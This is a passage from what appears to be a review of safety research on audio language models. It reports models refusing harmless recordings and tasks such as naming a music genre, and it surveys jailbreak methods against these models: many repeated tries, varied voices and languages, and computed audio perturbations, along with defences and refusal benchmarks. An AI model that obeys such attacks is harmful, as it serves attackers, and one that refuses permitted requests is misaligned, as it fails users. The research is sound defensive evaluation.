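The simple formula overstates the success rate of repeated tries across a set of requests, because some requests are much harder than others. Suppose half the requests have a 2% chance of succeeding on each try and the other half never succeed. The average chance is 1%, so the formula predicts that 63% of requests will succeed within 100 tries. The true figure would be 43%, and more tries could never raise it above 50%.

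Hughes and colleagues found that their results roughly followed a power law,

$$-\log(\text{attack success rate}) = aN^{-b},$$

with values of *a* and *b* fitted to each model. If *b* were 0.3, for example, ten times as many tries would halve the left-hand side. A model with an attack success rate of 25% would then reach 50% after ten times as many tries, and 71% after a hundred times as many. If every request had the same chance and all tries were independent, the first tenfold increase alone would take the rate from 25% to 94%.

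Growth is therefore slower than the simple formula suggests, but Hughes and colleagues found no point at which it stopped. The curve was regular enough for developers to extrapolate from it. From the first 1,000 tries, the researchers predicted the audio results at 7,200 tries with an average error of 2.5 percentage points.

### Ten open-weight models and two defences

In their May 2026 comparison, Feng and colleagues tested two attacks with 20 tries each per request, which is more realistic than 7,200. For each of 100 harmful requests, they made one set of 20 recordings by editing a single recording with software, for instance by changing its pitch or adding noise. They made a second set of 20 by using a synthesiser to speak the request in different voices, moods, accents and languages. A set counted as a success if any of its 20 recordings got a harmful answer.

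Feng and colleagues also tested three kinds of rewording, with one try each. The table gives attack success rates in percent, averaged over ten open-weight models.

| Request | No added defence | VoiceShield filter | Protective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 7.1 | 4.4 | 0.3 |
| Conventional text jailbreak, spoken | 17.6 | 0.4 | 7.3 |
| Role play | 37.6 | 16.2 | 9.7 |
| Hidden among harmless tasks | 16.5 | 15.2 | 9.3 |
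| 20 edited recordings | 22.3 | 18.9 | 2.2 |
| 20 voices and languages | 45.8 | 44.1 | 9.8 |

The set of voices and languages had the highest rate, but it is hard to compare with role play because it had 20 tries and role play had one. The models always chose their most probable next word, so the same recording should have produced the same answer every time. The rise from 7.1% to 45.8% must therefore come from differences between the recordings. Still, 45.8% is well below the 77% expected from 20 independent tries with a 7.1% chance of success each.

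The test does not show which differences mattered. Most of the 20 recordings were in languages other than English, so the words changed along with the voice. Feng and colleagues list the languages, moods and accents of the successful recordings but caution that these counts do not show what caused their success.

VoiceShield stopped nearly all of the conventional jailbreaks but almost none of the attacks that used different voices and languages. An attacker with 20 recordings can also try 20 times to get past the filter. The protective instruction worked far better against both sets of recordings, though both defences made the models refuse harmless requests more often.

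The models differ widely, which the averages don't show. The next table gives each model's attack success rates in percent. The last column gives the rates when the test with voices and languages was repeated with the protective instruction added.

| Model | Plain request | 20 edited recordings | 20 voices and languages | Same, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small (24B) | 19 | 40 | 66 | 5 |
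| MiDashengLM | 13 | 37 | 60 | 23 |
| MOSS-Audio (8B) | 7 | 34 | 59 | 9 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 22 | 62 | 55 | 1 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 2 | 13 | 53 | 3 |
| Voxtral Mini (3B) | 6 | 24 | 53 | 12 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 0 | 3 | 44 | 13 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 1 | 3 | 32 | 6 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 0 | 1 | 24 | 4 |
| MOSS-Audio (4B) | 1 | 6 | 12 | 22 |

Models that did well on plain requests could still fail against the other attacks. Fun-Audio-Chat gave no harmful answers to plain requests but failed on 44 of the 100 when it received them in 20 voices and languages. Phi-4-Multimodal went from 2 to 53. Among the models that still answered most harmless requests, Qwen3-Omni resisted the attacks best, and editing the recording had almost no effect on it. The smaller MOSS-Audio had the lowest failure rate without a defence but became less safe with the protective instruction. Feng and colleagues do not explain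 why.

Their judge's verdicts agreed well with people's (kappa of 0.858), and a check with Whisper confirmed that the altered recordings were still intelligible. Preparing, sending and judging 20 voices and languages took only about 75 seconds per request on the researchers' own hardware, though role play took 12 seconds.

### What access to the weights allows

Someone who runs a downloaded model can make as many attempts as their hardware allows, and no provider can suspend their account. They can also attack the model more directly by using its weights to calculate how a small change at each point in a recording would affect the answer, then adjusting the recording step by step until the model begins to comply. This adds a faint pattern of noise, called a perturbation, computed for that model and that recording.

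Djanibekov, Mukhituly and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRIT*, did this with Qwen2-Audio and LLaMA-Omni. They used 246 harmful requests from AdvBench in three synthetic voices.

| Recording | Qwen2-Audio, attack success (%) | LLaMA-Omni, attack success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Clean speech | 0 | 0 |
| Speech with random noise | 0 | 0 |
| Speech with computed perturbation | 79.47 | 91.69 |

Random noise had no effect, so the attack succeeded because of the pattern and not because of poor sound quality. Tests with ordinary noise therefore reveal little about what an attacker who has the weights can do.

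The scoring looked for typical phrases of agreement or refusal, so these rates count how often a model began to comply, which is a looser standard than giving a harmful answer. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen2-Audio agreed to supply a book promoting illegal drugs and then summarised *The Great Gatsby*. The 0% for clean speech also depends on the scoring, since LLaMA-Omni gave harmful answers to more than half of the plain spoken requests in *JALMBench*. The contrast between clean and perturbed speech is convincing, but the exact rates are less so.

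Whisper still transcribed most words in the perturbed audio correctly, but it tended to get the sensitive ones wrong, in one case turning "bomb" into "van". A filter applied to the transcript could therefore miss a request that the audio language model interpreted correctly.

Djanibekov and colleagues propose a defence that first finds the neurons in the model that react most strongly to the perturbation. It then runs the model on a cleaned copy of the recording and copies those neurons' values into the run on the original. The researchers tested the defence on Qwen2-Audio and had another language model rate, on a scale from 1 to 10, how useful Qwen2-Audio's answers to ordinary questions were.

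| Defence | Attacks stopped (%) | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.5 | 6.77 |
| Removing noise from the recording | 99.2 | 6.28 |
| Replacing 5% of neuron values in the backbone | 96.3 | 6.80 |
| Replacing 20% of neuron values in the backbone | 99.1 | 6.83 |

Simple noise removal stopped as many attacks but made the answers less useful. Replacing values in the backbone kept them as useful as before, though the model made slightly more mistakes transcribing speech. The defence's main drawback is that it takes three times as much processing as a normal answer, plus the noise removal, which is a lot for a voice product that has to reply at once.

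The defence's success against attacks is probably overstated. To measure how many attacks it stopped, the researchers copied values from the original clean recording, which a real service would not have. They used noise removal to produce a cleaned copy only when measuring usefulness. They also computed the perturbations against the undefended model, whereas a determined attacker would take the defence into account.

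People who run the model themselves can leave out this defence or retrain the model, so perturbed audio matters more when the target is someone else's product. An attacker can't change that product's model but can still send it audio or play sound near someone using it.

In work presented in May 2026, researchers extended such an attack to commercial products built on open models. There is much less evidence for models with private weights. *AudioJailbreak* (2025), which is unrelated to the benchmark with almost the same name, describes a single case with the commercial GPT-4o Audio. A user asked how many stars the solar system has, and the perturbed audio made the model ignore the question and give the response the attacker wanted. This shows that the attack can work, but one case is not enough to estimate a success rate.

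### Attempts that a commercial service can limit

A commercial provider can limit the number of requests per account and close the accounts of users who repeatedly make harmful requests. Neither measure stops an attack that works on the first attempt, so the results for language and delivery still apply to commercial services. But the measured effects are small for plain requests to commercial models. Reverberation has a much larger effect, but none of these studies tested it on a commercial model.

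Limits on the number of tries matter most against attacks that rely on repetition. At a 2% chance per try, a cap of ten tries instead of 100 cuts the chance of success from 87% to 18%. The cap must be low to be useful, because in the text version of their experiment, Hughes and colleagues found that 53% to 71% of the eventual successes against GPT and Claude models came within the first 100 of 10,000 tries. An attacker can also spread the tries over several accounts, so the provider has to recognise that they belong together. Hundreds of refused versions of one request should be fairly easy to notice, so the success rates after 7,200 tries are a poor guide to what an attacker could achieve on a closely watched service.

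The results for 20 recordings are closer to what an attacker might achieve before a provider reacts, but they come only from open-weight models without provider monitoring.

Attackers who use computed perturbations largely avoid these controls if the product uses open weights, because they can prepare the recording privately and may need to send only the finished version.

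## Harmless requests that are refused

A test with only harmful requests can't rank models, because a model that refuses everything would score 100%. The next table compares two invented models, each given 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

| Invented model | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 60 |
| B | 85 | 5 |

A ranks first when only harmful requests are counted. Compared with B, it would give at most ten fewer harmful answers, but it would refuse 55 more people who made harmless requests.

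In one harmless request from *OR-Bench* (2024), a test for text models, a shop owner asks which shoplifting methods to look out for.

### When the background makes a request harmless

In speech, background sounds may suggest that a request is harmless when the words alone do not. For example, someone asking for the fastest way to break down a front door could be a burglar, but if sirens and a crackling fire are audible, they are more likely trying to get people out.

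*AOR-Bench* (Yang, Chun and colleagues, 2026) is a test built from recordings of this kind. The researchers wrote scripts for 50 scenes in six categories: agriculture, cooking, emergencies, games, shows and sports. They used the video generator Sora 2 to turn each script into a video, then kept only the soundtrack. Gemini 3 described each soundtrack and proposed sentences that sound harmful alone but make sense in the scene, and the researchers corrected its drafts. Four language models, given a written description of the scene, then voted on whether each sentence was harmless. The researchers used a speech synthesiser to read out ten approved sentences per scene and mixed the speech with the soundtrack.

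The set is built from 500 sentences that count as harmless when recorded with a soundtrack and harmful without it. Variations in the speaker's gender, mood and speed bring the full set to 3,000 recordings, but the researchers found that these variations had no consistent effect across models.

Three people checked a sample of 50 recordings. They judged the speech harmful on its own in 92.0% of cases and harmless with its background sound in 95.3%. These labels depend on the background sound being genuine, but anyone can play a siren next to a microphone, so a model that complied whenever it heard one would be easy to trick. Some of the refusals that *AOR-Bench* counts as errors are therefore defensible.

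The test has three measures. The over-refusal rate $O$ is the share of harmless recordings that a model refuses, so lower is better. The true-refusal rate $T$ is the share of harmful recordings that it refuses, so higher is better. The combined score, which the paper calls the MB-Score, is the harmonic mean of $T$ and the share of harmless recordings that the model does not refuse:

$$\text{combined score} = \frac{2\,T\,(1-O)}{T+(1-O)}.$$

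A low value for either part lowers the score. The invented model A would score 56% and the invented model B 90%. A system that refused everything would score 0%. A system that refused half of all requests at random would score 50%, so a score near 50% is poor.

### Twelve models from six families

The paper tabulates each model's over-refusal rate and combined score but not its true-refusal rate, so the true-refusal rates below are calculated from the other two measures. Each one corresponds to a whole number of refusals out of 500, which suggests the calculation is right. All figures are percentages.

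| Model | Access | Over-refusal rate | True-refusal rate | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | commercial | 38.2 | 48.2 | 54.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | commercial | 66.2 | 82.6 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | commercial | 43.8 | 55.6 | 55.9 |
| GPT-Audio | commercial | 42.8 | 41.6 | 48.2 |
| GPT-Audio-Mini | commercial | 20.2 | 26.0 | 39.2 |
| Step-Audio-2 | commercial | 44.2 | 56.0 | 55.9 |
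| Step-Audio-2-mini | open-weight | 26.8 | 63.6 | 68.1 |
| MiMo-V2-Omni | commercial | 45.4 | 56.8 | 55.7 |
| MiMo-Audio | open-weight | 18.0 | 41.2 | 54.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio | open-weight | 17.8 | 83.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni | open-weight | 48.8 | 68.8 | 58.7 |
| Kimi-Audio | open-weight | 30.0 | 90.4 | 78.9 |

The paper counts seven closed and five open models without listing them. Five of the twelve have published weights, so Step-Audio-2 and MiMo-V2-Omni must be among the seven closed ones.

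The five Gemini and GPT-Audio models refused an average of 42% of the harmless recordings and 51% of the harmful ones. The seven Qwen, MiMo, Step-Audio and Kimi models refused an average of 33% of the harmless recordings and 66% of the harmful ones. The Gemini and GPT-Audio models did worse on both measures, although results differ widely within each group.

GPT-Audio refused 214 harmless recordings and 208 harmful ones, so adding the background barely changed how often it refused. GPT-Audio-Mini has one of the lowest over-refusal rates, but mostly because it rarely refuses any request, harmless or harmful.

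Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio have the highest combined scores. Qwen2-Audio's refusals fell from 83.4% to 17.8% when the background sound was added. The model may have recognized the scene, or the extra sound may have disrupted its refusals, as noise and reverberation did for several open-weight models in earlier tests. Testing harmful speech mixed with an unrelated soundtrack would show which explanation is right, but the published results don't include this test.

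In the Qwen, MiMo, Step-Audio and GPT-Audio families, the newer or larger model has an over-refusal rate 17 to 31 points higher than the older or smaller one. This may be because a more capable model follows the speech better over the background sound and so reacts to the harmful-sounding words.

However, when Yang, Chun and colleagues added a written description of the background, the over-refusal rate fell for every model. The models could evidently make some use of the context once it was in words. Similarly, VoxSafeBench reports that models often respond more appropriately to a child when the text states that the speaker is a child.

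The true-refusal rates are lower than in other tests. The harmful sentences had to be plausible in an innocent scene, so they are less blatant than requests in collections like AdvBench. GPT-Audio's rate of 41.6% therefore doesn't mean that it would answer most requests for help with a serious crime.

The scoring also affects both rates. The judge, DeepSeek-V3, counted any statement of inability as a refusal, including claims that the model had no access to something. Some "over-refusals" may reflect trouble with the audio rather than excessive caution. Four other judges agreed with DeepSeek-V3 on at least 95% of MiMo-Audio's responses, but they used the same definition.

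### Three Gemini versions

The over-refusal rate rose by 28.0 percentage points from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite to 2.5 Flash-Lite, and the true-refusal rate rose by 34.4 points. Both rates were lower in Gemini 3 Flash than in 2.5 Flash-Lite, by 22.4 and 27.0 points respectively, but this comparison also involves a change of tier, since Flash-Lite is Google's smaller model line.

The difference between the two rates shows how well a model separates harmful from harmless recordings. It was 10.0 points for the first version of Gemini, 16.4 for the second and 11.8 for the third. The versions therefore differed much more in how readily they refused than in how well they told the two kinds of recording apart.

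A test with only harmful recordings would have shown a large improvement followed by a large decline. The fall in Gemini 1.5 Pro's refusals in *AHELM* could have a similar explanation, but that test included no harmless requests to check this.

### Instructions and reasoning

Yang, Chun and colleagues also compared three system instructions, which told the model to be helpful, to make sure it understood the request, or to follow strict ethical rules. The instruction to follow ethical rules generally produced the most refusals of harmless recordings, with a refusal rate of 100% in some cases, though MiMo-Audio's rate changed little. The instruction to make sure it understood the request raised refusals in some models and lowered them in others. A company that writes its own instruction for a voice product may therefore get a very different over-refusal rate from the published one.

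In another experiment, the researchers asked three models to describe the background and infer the speaker's intention before answering. Over-refusal fell from 43.0% to 18.0% for GPT-Audio, from 43.2% to 20.6% for MiMo-V2-Omni and from 31.2% to 5.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. Gemini's starting rate is well below the 43.8% in the main results, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. It also gives no true-refusal rates for this experiment, so the models may also have answered more harmful requests.

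In tests on three open-weight models, a method that alters a model's internal numerical values to discourage refusal somewhat reduced refusals of harmless requests. However, it could also reduce refusals of harmful speech, and the combined score fell.

### The cost of added defences

Feng and colleagues included 100 harmless spoken requests in their comparison of ten open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of these requests that each model refused with no added defence, with the VoiceShield filter and with a protective instruction.

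| Model | No added defence | VoiceShield filter | Protective instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voxtral Small (24B) | 1 | 14 | 51 |
| MiDashengLM | 5 | 22 | 14 |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 6 | 23 | 53 |
| Voxtral Mini (3B) | 10 | 25 | 29 |
| MOSS-Audio (8B) | 12 | 25 | 59 |
| Fun-Audio-Chat | 14 | 26 | 26 |
| DeSTA2.5-Audio | 18 | 29 | 52 |
| Phi-4-Multimodal | 24 | 33 | 62 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 25 | 37 | 40 |
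| MOSS-Audio (4B) | 56 | 73 | 75 |
| Average | 17.1 | 30.7 | 46.1 |

VoiceShield added between 9 and 17 points for every model. The increases were similar, as expected, because the filter blocks the same requests whichever model comes after it. The effect of the protective instruction depends on how each model interprets it. The instruction added 9 points for MiDashengLM and 50 for Voxtral Small, even though it included a direction to answer harmless requests normally.

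For plain harmful requests, the instruction prevented about 7 harmful answers per 100 and added 29 refusals per 100 harmless requests. VoiceShield prevented about 3 harmful answers and added nearly 14 refusals. If a service received equal numbers of both kinds of request, either defence would refuse four or five extra harmless requests for each harmful answer it prevented. The instruction is more worthwhile for a service under attack, because it also stopped most attacks that used different voices and languages.

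Real services receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones, which makes over-refusal a bigger problem. But the harmless requests in this test can involve drugs, fraud or violence, so refusal rates would probably be much lower for everyday questions. The judge agreed well with people about which responses were refusals (kappa of 0.813).

Without added defences, there is also a trade-off between models. Those that refused more harmless requests tended to answer fewer plain harmful ones, with a rank correlation of −0.81, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders. Voxtral Small refused only one harmless request but answered 19 of the 100 harmful ones. The smaller MOSS-Audio, which appeared very resistant to attacks, refused more than half of the harmless requests.

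The trade-off between avoiding harmful answers and accepting harmless requests varies between models. Neither Fun-Audio-Chat nor Qwen3-Omni gave harmful answers to plain requests, but Fun-Audio-Chat refused 14 harmless requests and Qwen3-Omni refused 25.

### Tasks that a model declines altogether

Some models also refuse audio tasks that seem harmless. *A Preliminary Exploration with GPT-4o Voice Mode* (2025) found that GPT-4o declined to classify music by genre, among other tasks that competing models performed. In *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), a test of speech understanding for Southeast Asian languages, GPT-4o answered only 10.5% of questions about recognising a speaker, but all of those answers were correct. The researchers suspect that the low response rate is due to a privacy policy against identifying people by voice.

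OpenAI may have intended the model to refuse to identify speakers, so this isn't necessarily over-refusal. The risk in naming a musical genre is harder to see. Neither kind of refusal would show up in a test built from harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

OpenAI also measured over-refusal by converting its text tests to synthetic speech. According to the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), GPT-4o avoided over-refusal in 82% of cases with audio and 81% with text. Speech alone apparently did not make the model more cautious, but the converted tests contain none of the background sounds that *AOR-Bench* relies on.

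### Do commercial models refuse too much?

In *AOR-Bench*, the seven commercial models refused 43% of the harmless recordings on average, compared with 28% for the five open-weight models. But the commercial models refused fewer of the harmful recordings, 52% compared with 69%. The requests in this benchmark are unusual, so the pattern may not hold for other requests.

No study that found commercial models safer on harmful speech measured how often they refuse harmless requests. Savoldi and colleagues found the fewest unsafe responses in three commercial models, but RedVox has no set of harmless requests. Han and colleagues also report results only for harmful requests, but they provide some indirect evidence by testing whether models understood the harm. Muse Spark 1.2 refused 84.1% of the requests and had understood the harm in most of those cases. The open-weight VITA-1.5 refused 26.0%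 but had understood the harm in only about a sixth of those cases. A model that refuses without understanding may be reacting to individual words, which would also make it refuse harmless requests. Muse Spark's refusals seem better founded, but confirming that would require testing it on harmless requests.

The evidence is somewhat better for Qwen3-Omni, the open-weight model that came closest to the commercial ones in RedVox. It had the second-highest over-refusal rate of the twelve models in *AOR-Bench*, and without added defences it refused more harmless requests than all but one of the ten models that Feng and colleagues tested. Some of its good results on harmful speech may therefore come from a general readiness to refuse.

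No comparable figures exist for GPT-Realtime-2, GPT-Live or Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in these studies.

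## Developers' own safety results and tests of finished voice products

OpenAI has published the most detailed safety figures for GPT-Live. Developers can test a model before release, with or without its filters, and on recordings of their own users, but few publish the results.

### What 38 releases document

Savoldi and colleagues surveyed the latest speech model from each model family, 34 open-weight and four commercial. They searched each model's documentation for words such as "safety", "jailbreak" and "red teaming" (testers' attempts to provoke harmful output). They found documented safety evaluations for 11 models, all open-weight.

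Three more releases (Gemma 4, Gemini 3 and Amazon's Nova 2.0 Sonic) mention safety tests without naming the languages. The tests of Gemma 4 and Gemini 3 used text and images, not speech. The survey lists no evaluation for the other two commercial models, GPT-Realtime-2 and xAI's Grok Voice Agent. A keyword search can miss tests described in other words or published elsewhere, so the true number may be higher than 11.

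Eight of the 11 releases describe no safety training, data filtering or other guardrail, and a documented evaluation doesn't mean that the developer trained the model to refuse. Documentation is also a poor guide to how safely a model behaves. For example, Qwen3-Omni, one of the eight, did far better in RedVox than the more thoroughly documented Phi-4-Multimodal.

Only three releases report an evaluation in a language other than English. SeaLLMs-Audio covers English and three Southeast Asian languages, Raon Speech covers English and Korean, and Phi-4-Multimodal covers eight languages.

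### Microsoft's tests of Phi-4-Multimodal

The *Phi-4-Mini Technical Report* (2025) describes how Microsoft trained Phi-4-Multimodal to refuse harmful spoken requests. Microsoft converted its written safety training data to synthetic speech and used the recordings in much the same way as the text. The table gives the percentage of the trained model's responses that contained harmful content in Microsoft's tests.

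| Kind of content | Phi-4-Multimodal, typed | Phi-4-Multimodal, spoken | GPT-4o, spoken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Sexual | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Self-harm | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Hateful | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Average | 4 | 3.25 | 1 |

On these figures, Phi-4-Multimodal was about as safe in speech as in text, although GPT-4o did better. Microsoft acknowledges that the training recordings contained only voices, with no other sounds, and that it did not train the model against audio-based jailbreaks. This is consistent with Feng and colleagues' later results, in which the model resisted plain spoken harmful requests but often failed when the voice and language varied.

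Microsoft tested the model with known jailbreaks in text. The rate of harmful responses was 4% without the jailbreaks and 2.25% with them, which Microsoft takes as a sign that the model recognises them. Microsoft's report gives no such figure for spoken jailbreaks.

The language coverage is also narrower than the RedVox survey suggests. Savoldi and colleagues list Phi-4-Multimodal as evaluated with speech in eight languages, but Microsoft breaks down harm rates by language only for typed prompts. For speech, it gives a single set of rates. Its separate speech test compared transcription accuracy across languages, ages and genders, and accuracy was not far lower for any group.

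In another test, models were asked to infer a speaker's personal characteristics, such as religion or medical condition, from their voice. The recordings contained only statements with no obvious connection to the answer, such as "Fire is hot." Phi-4-Multimodal made an inference in 27% of cases and Qwen2-Audio in 49%. A system instruction reduced Phi-4-Multimodal's rate to 0.4%. GPT-4o's rate was 2% with a similar instruction from Microsoft. Anyone who downloads Phi-4-Multimodal has to add such an instruction themselves.

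A separate group at Microsoft manually tried to provoke harmful responses from the model. The group found it more vulnerable to persuasion, which worked mostly in French and Italian, and to manipulation of the context. Microsoft gives no success rates for these attempts. It advises developers to add their own filters and instructions.

### OpenAI's results for GPT-4o in 2024

OpenAI published the *GPT-4o System Card* in August 2024, soon after the first subscribers received Advanced Voice Mode. GPT-4o avoided unsafe responses to 95% of typed prompts and 93% of spoken prompts in text tests that OpenAI had converted to speech. OpenAI concluded that the model's text safety training had carried over to speech.

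Unsafe responses rose from 5% to 7%. OpenAI doesn't report the number of prompts, so readers can't tell whether chance could explain the increase. Another test found no difference in safety behaviour between 27 English voices from a wide range of countries.

The *GPT-4o System Card* also describes the filters OpenAI added to GPT-4o, which processes sound directly. The company transcribed the user's speech and the model's answer, ran its text classifier on both, and blocked the answer if either appeared harmful. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, tried to provoke failures. In the last phase, they used the iPhone app.

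OpenAI says its synthetic test recordings may not reflect the intonation, background noise and overlapping voices of real calls. During testing, it also saw signs that safeguards weakened when the audio was poor, noisy or echoing, or when someone interrupted the model. It calls this evidence anecdotal and gives no rates. Roh and colleagues later measured a large effect of reverberation, but only on open-weight models.

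OpenAI reported both wanted and unwanted refusals for one task, speaker identification. It had trained GPT-4o not to identify people by their voices but to name the source of a famous quotation. Between an early version and the released one, correct refusals rose from 83% to 98%, and correct answers to the harmless quotation requests rose from 70% to 83%. This training probably also explains why GPT-4o answered so few speaker-recognition questions in *SEA-SpeechBench*.

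### GPT-Live in July 2026

On 8 July 2026, OpenAI published the system card for GPT-Live, which replaced Advanced Voice Mode in ChatGPT. Automated checks examine what the user says and what the model answers during a conversation. If they detect something potentially unsafe, the system can steer or interrupt the answer, play a spoken safety message, or show sources of help as text. In higher-risk cases, it can end the call. OpenAI can also degrade the service for users who repeatedly abuse it in conversations about biological or chemical weapons, and may take action against their accounts. OpenAI doesn't report how often the checks detect harmful content or interrupt harmless conversations.

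OpenAI compared GPT-Live-1 and GPT-Live-1 mini with the models behind the two corresponding versions of Advanced Voice Mode. It took one set of prompts from voice conversations that users had agreed to share, and removed personal information from them. The table gives the safety scores, where 1 is the best possible.

| Category, real prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Change | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini | Change |
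|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | +0.01 | 0.97 | 0.95 | −0.02 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | +0.23 | 0.60 | 0.94 | +0.34 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.84 | +0.06 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.00 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.00 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | −0.06 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.00 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | +0.07 | 0.81 | 0.92 | +0.11 |

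For the other set, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies, aimed them at difficult cases and converted them to speech.

| Category, synthetic prompts | Advanced Voice Mode | GPT-Live-1 | Change | Advanced Voice Mode mini | GPT-Live-1 mini | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.76 | 0.97 | +0.21 | 0.85 | 0.95 | +0.10 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.63 | 0.97 | +0.34 | 0.63 | 0.97 | +0.34 |
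| Mental health | 0.57 | 0.84 | +0.27 | 0.47 | 0.81 | +0.34 |
| Personal data | 0.90 | 0.97 | +0.07 | 0.79 | 0.97 | +0.18 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.72 | 0.91 | +0.19 | 0.72 | 0.89 | +0.17 |
| Self-harm | 0.72 | 0.98 | +0.26 | 0.71 | 0.96 | +0.25 |
| Hate | 0.87 | 1.00 | +0.13 | 0.82 | 0.98 | +0.16 |
| Gore | 0.61 | 0.97 | +0.36 | 0.80 | 0.96 | +0.16 |

OpenAI doesn't define the scores, but they are presumably the share of responses judged safe. If so, a response that was safe by accident would raise the score. OpenAI says the model received the synthetic prompts as audio. For the real prompts, it says that it transcribes the audio, generates the model's response and then evaluates it, so it is unclear whether the model received the recording or only the transcript.

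The new models improved much more on synthetic prompts than on real ones. Across the six categories in both tables, GPT-Live-1 leads its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, by an average of 22 points on synthetic prompts and 4 points on real ones. Nearly all of the 4-point lead comes from the illicit behaviour category, and the two have almost the same average on real prompts across the other five.

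OpenAI expects the two sets to give different results. The synthetic prompts are written to present clear risks. Real users are often more ambiguous, have longer conversations and keep trying to steer the model towards unsafe answers. OpenAI warns that good results on synthetic prompts may not carry over to real use, so the smaller lead is probably the better guide to what users would notice.

GPT-Live could pass work to OpenAI's text models in these tests, so some of the improvement may be due to those models' safety training. The card doesn't state whether the automated checks were also running.

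### Two declines and the missing sample sizes

On real prompts, GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance fell from 0.88 to 0.82, and the mini model's score for sexual content fell from 0.97 to 0.95. OpenAI describes both declines as slight and not statistically significant. If the scores are shares of safe responses, GPT-Live-1's failures on emotional reliance rose by half, from 12% to 18%.

Whether a difference is statistically significant depends on the number of prompts, which OpenAI doesn't give. For two scores $p_1$ and $p_2$, each measured on $n$ prompts, a standard test at the 5% level counts a difference as significant if

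$$|p_1-p_2| > 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{n}}.$$

A fall from 0.88 to 0.82 would be statistically significant with about 270 prompts or more, so if OpenAI used a test like this one, the emotional reliance category must have had fewer.

The same standard applies to the improvements, for which OpenAI reports no significance tests. The mini model's mental health score rose from 0.78 to 0.84 on real prompts, which would be significant only with about 330 prompts or more. If the category is no larger than the one for emotional reliance, this rise could also be due to chance. GPT-Live-1's rise from 0.74 to 0.97 for illicit behaviour would be significant with fewer than 20 prompts, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

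### Why the choice of prompts favours the newer model

OpenAI built the set of real prompts around cases in which Advanced Voice Mode was not yet giving ideal responses, and focused the synthetic set on areas where it expected its existing models to do badly. Both choices help test whether known problems have gone away, but they distort comparisons between old and new models.

Suppose an old model and a new model are equally safe. Each responds unsafely to 100 of the same 1,000 prompts, but they share only 10 of these failures. A tester then builds a test from the 100 prompts that the old model failed and 100 that it passed.

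| Prompts | Safe responses, old model | Safe responses, new model |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 900 | 900 |
| 100 that the old model failed | 0 | 90 |
| 100 that the old model passed | 100 | about 90 |
| The test of 200 | 100 (50%) | about 180 (90%) |

The two models are equally safe on the full set, but the new one appears far safer because the tester started from the old one's failures. Starting from the new model's failures would have reversed the result.

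The distortion is smaller if both models fail on the same prompts, which is quite likely when they come from one developer. It is also smaller if the old model's responses vary from run to run, because that model will then pass some of the prompts it failed earlier when it is tested again.

The choice of prompts probably affected OpenAI's figures more in some categories than in others. On real prompts, Advanced Voice Mode scored 0.96 for sexual content and for personal data, so it can't have failed on many of those prompts when OpenAI scored it. Its score of 0.74 for illicit behaviour leaves more room for distortion. GPT-Live-1's improvement on real prompts was largest in that category and may also be the most exaggerated, but the published scores don't show by how much.

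GPT-Live-1 scored lower than the old model on emotional reliance, even though the prompts were chosen for the old model's weaknesses, which should make the new one look better. The decline is therefore somewhat more worrying than its lack of statistical significance suggests.

OpenAI could avoid most of the problem by scoring both models on a random sample of conversations, or by adding an equal number of prompts that GPT-Live handled badly. *AHELM* compared pairs of versions on questions that had not been chosen for the older version's failures. OpenAI cautions that neither set reflects how often problems occur in ordinary use, so a score of 0.82 does not mean that 18% of conversations about emotional matters go wrong.

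Because OpenAI scores older models in their latest versions, the figures for Advanced Voice Mode describe the service around July 2026 and may differ from those published at its launch. The tables leave out any gain or loss in its safety between those dates, so they could understate or overstate the total progress since launch. Readers therefore can't work out a long-term trend by combining figures from successive system cards. The 93% for GPT-4o in 2024 also comes from different prompts, so it isn't directly comparable with GPT-Live's scores.

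### Red teaming without the filters

For GPT-Live, OpenAI had internal and outside testers attack the models without any system-level safeguards. This shows the effect of the models' own training, which those safeguards might otherwise hide. The testers started with a version that had no safety training, then completed two more rounds as OpenAI added safety training. They tested topics including scams, impersonation, self-harm, voices that sound like a child's, and altered audio.

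The early results led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model's handling of voice cloning and impersonation already complied with OpenAI's policies. OpenAI concludes that later rounds confirmed its countermeasures were robust, but it does not report success rates or the number of attempts or testers. Despite OpenAI's work on emotional reliance, it is the only category in which GPT-Live-1 scored below its predecessor on real prompts. The countermeasures may have fixed the problems testers found without improving the model's responses to harder cases from real conversations.

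### Google's and Amazon's documents

Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, published in March 2026, lists the kinds of testing the company carried out, including automated tests during and after training, human evaluations by specialist teams and a review before release. It doesn't give safety rates or changes from an earlier model. For risks and countermeasures, it refers readers to the card for Gemini 3 Pro, which Flash Live is based on.

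The card's capability results are much more specific. They include a score of 90.8% for multi-step travel booking from spoken instructions, alongside the scores of two predecessors. The card does not show whether the model became more or less likely to answer a harmful request. Han and colleagues provide an outside measurement, an unsafe rate of 46.2% in their smart-glasses test.

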